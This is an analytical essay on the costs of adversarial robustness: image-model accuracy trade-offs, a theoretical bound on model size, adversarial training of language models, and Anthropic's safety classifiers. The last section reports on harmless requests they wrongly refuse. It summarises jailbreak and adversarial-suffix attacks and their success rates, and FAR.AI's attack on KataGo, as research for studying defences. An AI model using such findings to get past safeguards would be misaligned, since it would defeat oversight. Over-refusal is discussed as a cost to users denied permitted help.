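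Robust networks lose less accuracy than they did in 2017, when Mądry and colleagues' network misclassified 12.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 images. The most robust network on the RobustBench leaderboard now misclassifies only 6.4% and withstands far more attacks. The best ordinary networks make almost no errors on this dataset, so robustness still lowers accuracy by about six percentage points. Much of the early loss was avoidable, as Yang and colleagues argued, but nobody has yet shown how to avoid the rest.

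### More parameters

*A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (Bubeck and Sellke, 2021) proves a result that bears on Christiano's 2018 guess about network size. It measures a model's robustness by its Lipschitz constant, the largest change in output per unit of change in the input, which is small for a smooth model.

Suppose a model has p parameters and n training examples with d input dimensions each. The labels contain some noise, and the model fits them so closely that it must be fitting part of the noise. For a wide range of data distributions, its Lipschitz constant is then at least about

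√(nd/p),

leaving out logarithms and a factor for how much of the noise it fits. Fitting the data at all takes about n parameters, which allows a constant no lower than about √d. Bringing the constant down to about 1 takes about nd parameters. For 50,000 images with 3,072 pixel values each, that means about 150 million parameters instead of 50,000.

The proof relies on the fact that, in high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value on almost all random inputs. The chance that one particular function with Lipschitz constant L fits n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p distinct functions, again ignoring logarithms. If p is much smaller than nd/L², probably none of them fits the labels.

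The bound is close to the best possible, because placing a smooth bump around each training example gives a robust fit with n(d + 1) parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke also estimated how large robust models need to be for real data, though they call these estimates highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so d should be smaller than the pixel count, but nobody knows by how much. For MNIST, they estimated that a robust model needs between 1 and 10 million parameters. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, robust accuracy jumped at about 200,000 parameters and was still rising at 3 million. For ImageNet, the estimate was 10 to 100 billion, at a time when robust networks had at most about a billion. If that is right, networks of the time were too small to be robust on ImageNet.

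The theorem gives a model size that is necessary for robustness but may not be sufficient. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) extends the theorem to more kinds of data and cites work on one type of model that stays fragile however many parameters it has. So the theorem supports Christiano's guess that robustness needs capacity, but not his further guess that adversarial training would succeed given enough capacity and data.

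Developers can also avoid the bound by not fitting the noise. Early stopping does this, and it was the most effective standard regulariser against robust overfitting. Many language models may avoid the bound too. A 7-billion-parameter model trained for one pass over a trillion tokens hardly overfits, so the theorem gives little reason to think it must be larger to be robust.

### Training compute

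Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a step of adversarial training, with the usual ten-step search for a bad input, takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step. Some earlier work wasted compute on models that were too large for the amount of data. A network less than a third the size of the previous record holder, trained with the same compute, was about one percentage point more accurate under attack.

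Even so, the best network is far less accurate than people. After removing images that the attack had made unrecognisable, Bartoldson and colleagues put its accuracy at 79.5% and people's at about 96.5%.

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) found much smaller trade-offs for text. They fine-tuned language models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters for tasks such as recognising spam. They then searched for a short string of tokens that made the model give the wrong answer when added to the text.

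Larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million.

Adversarial training quickly lowered the attack's success rate in models of every size. On several tasks, five rounds cut it from over 90% to below 20%, and accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved. In one spam test, adversarial training that used 0.001% as much compute as pretraining cut the success rate from 50% to below 10%. It took so little compute because the models had already had ordinary pretraining and needed only a short extra stage. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more compute than smaller ones.

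This protection took little compute, but it was narrow. After training against attack strings at the end of the text, larger models also resisted strings placed nearly at the end, though no model reliably resisted strings at the beginning. Protecting a general assistant against every kind of attack might take far more compute.

Howe and colleagues found that when the defender doubled the compute used for adversarial training, the attacker could keep the same success rate by using less than twice as much compute as before. This held at each model size, but the attacker's advantage shrank as models grew. If that trend continues, attacking a large enough model will eventually take more compute than defending it.

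### Wrong refusals and running costs

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and add a second model that blocks dangerous requests and answers. The second model uses extra compute on every request and sometimes blocks harmless ones. Redwood Research's injury filter rejected about a quarter of harmless story continuations. The system could replace a rejected continuation with another, but a person whose harmless question is blocked gets no answer.

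Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such a filter, meant mainly to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody found a single method that got an early prototype to answer all ten forbidden questions. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much compute to be practical. A revised version cut the success rate of 10,000 machine-written attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model and raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That increase is about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and could be due to chance.

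Those drawbacks still limited the system's use, according to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which presents its successor. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains how they were reduced. Judging each answer together with its request more than halved the number of successful attacks by human testers, but took 50% more compute. Anthropic therefore added a first check that uses very little compute. It reads the model's internal activations and sends only suspicious exchanges to the more compute-intensive classifier. The first check can raise many false alarms, because a false alarm sends the exchange to the second classifier instead of causing a refusal.

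The new system adds about 1% to running compute, less than a twentieth of what the old system added, and it protects better. In a month of real use, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests. Testers made 198,000 attempts to get past it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked across many questions. However, the filter covers a few subjects with fairly clear boundaries, and a filter for something vaguer, such as bad advice, would probably refuse more harmless requests.

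Defences can also make attacks less useful. Some methods that got past the older filter disguised the request so heavily that the model's score on an advanced science test fell from 74% to as low as 32%.

### A billion requests a day

To compare these costs, suppose a model answers a billion requests a day for one year, and that training it normally takes as much compute as running it for that year. The table counts extra compute as the number of ordinary requests it could have served:

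| Measure | Extra compute per day | Extra wrong answers per day | Harmless requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Adversarial training throughout, at the cost seen in images | 8 billion requests | 60 million | not measured |
| Short adversarial stage, at the cost seen in text classifiers | 10,000 requests | about 0 | not measured |
| 2025 safety classifiers | 237 million requests | 0 | 3.8 million |
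| Their successor | 10 million requests | 0 | 500,000 |

The second row assumes that every training step takes nine times as much compute and that ordinary accuracy falls by six points, as it does on CIFAR-10. No developer of a general-purpose model could accept that and remain competitive. The third row has a much smaller overhead, partly because its measure protects a narrow classifier against one kind of attack. The measures prevent different failures, so the one with the smallest overhead is not necessarily the best trade-off.

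The drawbacks of a safeguard that affects every request have to be weighed against its benefit on very few. Suppose one request in a million is an attempt to get help with a weapon, and these attempts succeed as often as in Anthropic's 2025 tests. Of 1,000 attempts, 860 would succeed without the classifiers and 44 with them. The 2025 classifiers would refuse about 4,700 harmless requests for each success they prevented. Their successor would refuse about 600 if it blocked the same share of attacks. Either number of refusals might be justified to prevent real help with a weapon, but not to prevent a rude reply.

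### The case for and against relying on standard training

For mild failures, the table supports relying on standard training. Every developer already uses it, so it requires nothing extra, and models trained this way make fewer mistakes as they grow. A defence that lowered ordinary accuracy by even one percentage point would cause 10 million extra wrong answers a day, which could easily exceed the number of attacks. Yang and colleagues point out that self-driving cars meet ordinary street signs far more often than doctored ones, so a designer who had to choose between accuracy and robustness might choose accuracy. More capable models may also have fewer weaknesses for an attacker to find.

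In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), the research organisation FAR.AI argued that worst-case robustness will probably keep lagging behind average ability. At the time, it knew of no machine learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood a well-resourced attack. Its main example is the Go program KataGo, which lost 97% of its games to an attacker trained with less than 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Go should be an easy case for robustness, since the aim of the game is to beat an opponent.

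The essay also describes a "robustness tax", the ability a developer gives up for robustness. In 2022, a leading method with proofs of robustness reached 84% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet pictures, which ordinary networks had reached four years earlier. If developers compete on ability, the most capable systems at any moment will tend to come from developers who did not give up ability for robustness.

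FAR.AI worries most about models that developers use to train or check other models, such as reward models, because training against them works like an attack. Its essay gives subjective probabilities of 20% that robustness is solved before AI transforms the world, 45% that it is solved afterwards and 35% that it never is. "Solved" means only that nobody can in practice exploit a system to cause a catastrophe, which is close to Christiano's limited standard.

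The overhead of safety classifiers has fallen, which is evidence against part of this argument because it shows that developers can reduce such overhead quickly when they have a commercial reason to. It is weaker evidence about reward models, which have to score every kind of answer instead of a few forbidden subjects. FAR.AI itself was more hopeful about making training methods tolerate vulnerable components than about making every component robust.

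### Measuring whether the cost falls with scale

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* proposes plotting ability and robustness against scale and comparing the slopes. If robustness improves more slowly than ability, the gap between them will widen as models grow, and if it improves faster, the gap will close.

Competitiveness depends on what developers give up for safety, so a more direct experiment would fix the level of safety and measure those losses at each model size. Researchers would train a series of models by the same recipe, from small to very large, and choose a target such as an attack success rate below 2%. For each model, they would record the extra compute needed to reach the target as a share of the total, the lost accuracy and the harmless requests refused. If all three fell as the models grew, developers would give up less to protect larger models.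 If the compute share fell only because refusals rose, the developer would be saving compute by making the model less useful to users.

The attacker's effort has to grow as well. A fixed attack gets easier to resist every year, so resisting it with less compute or less loss of accuracy and usefulness would mean little. Each model should face new attackers who know the defence, have a budget that grows with the model's and can use AI systems of similar ability. Howe and colleagues did part of this for spam detection with models of up to about 12 billion parameters. Nobody has published the same measurements for a series of leading general-purpose models.

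Such results would bear on the 2018 argument. If resisting strong, adaptive attacks took a small and shrinking share of total resources, Yudkowsky's prediction about competitive methods would look doubtful. If that share stayed large or grew as models became more capable, Christiano's hope for methods that scale like a cryptography library would look much less realistic, even if robust models were possible in principle.
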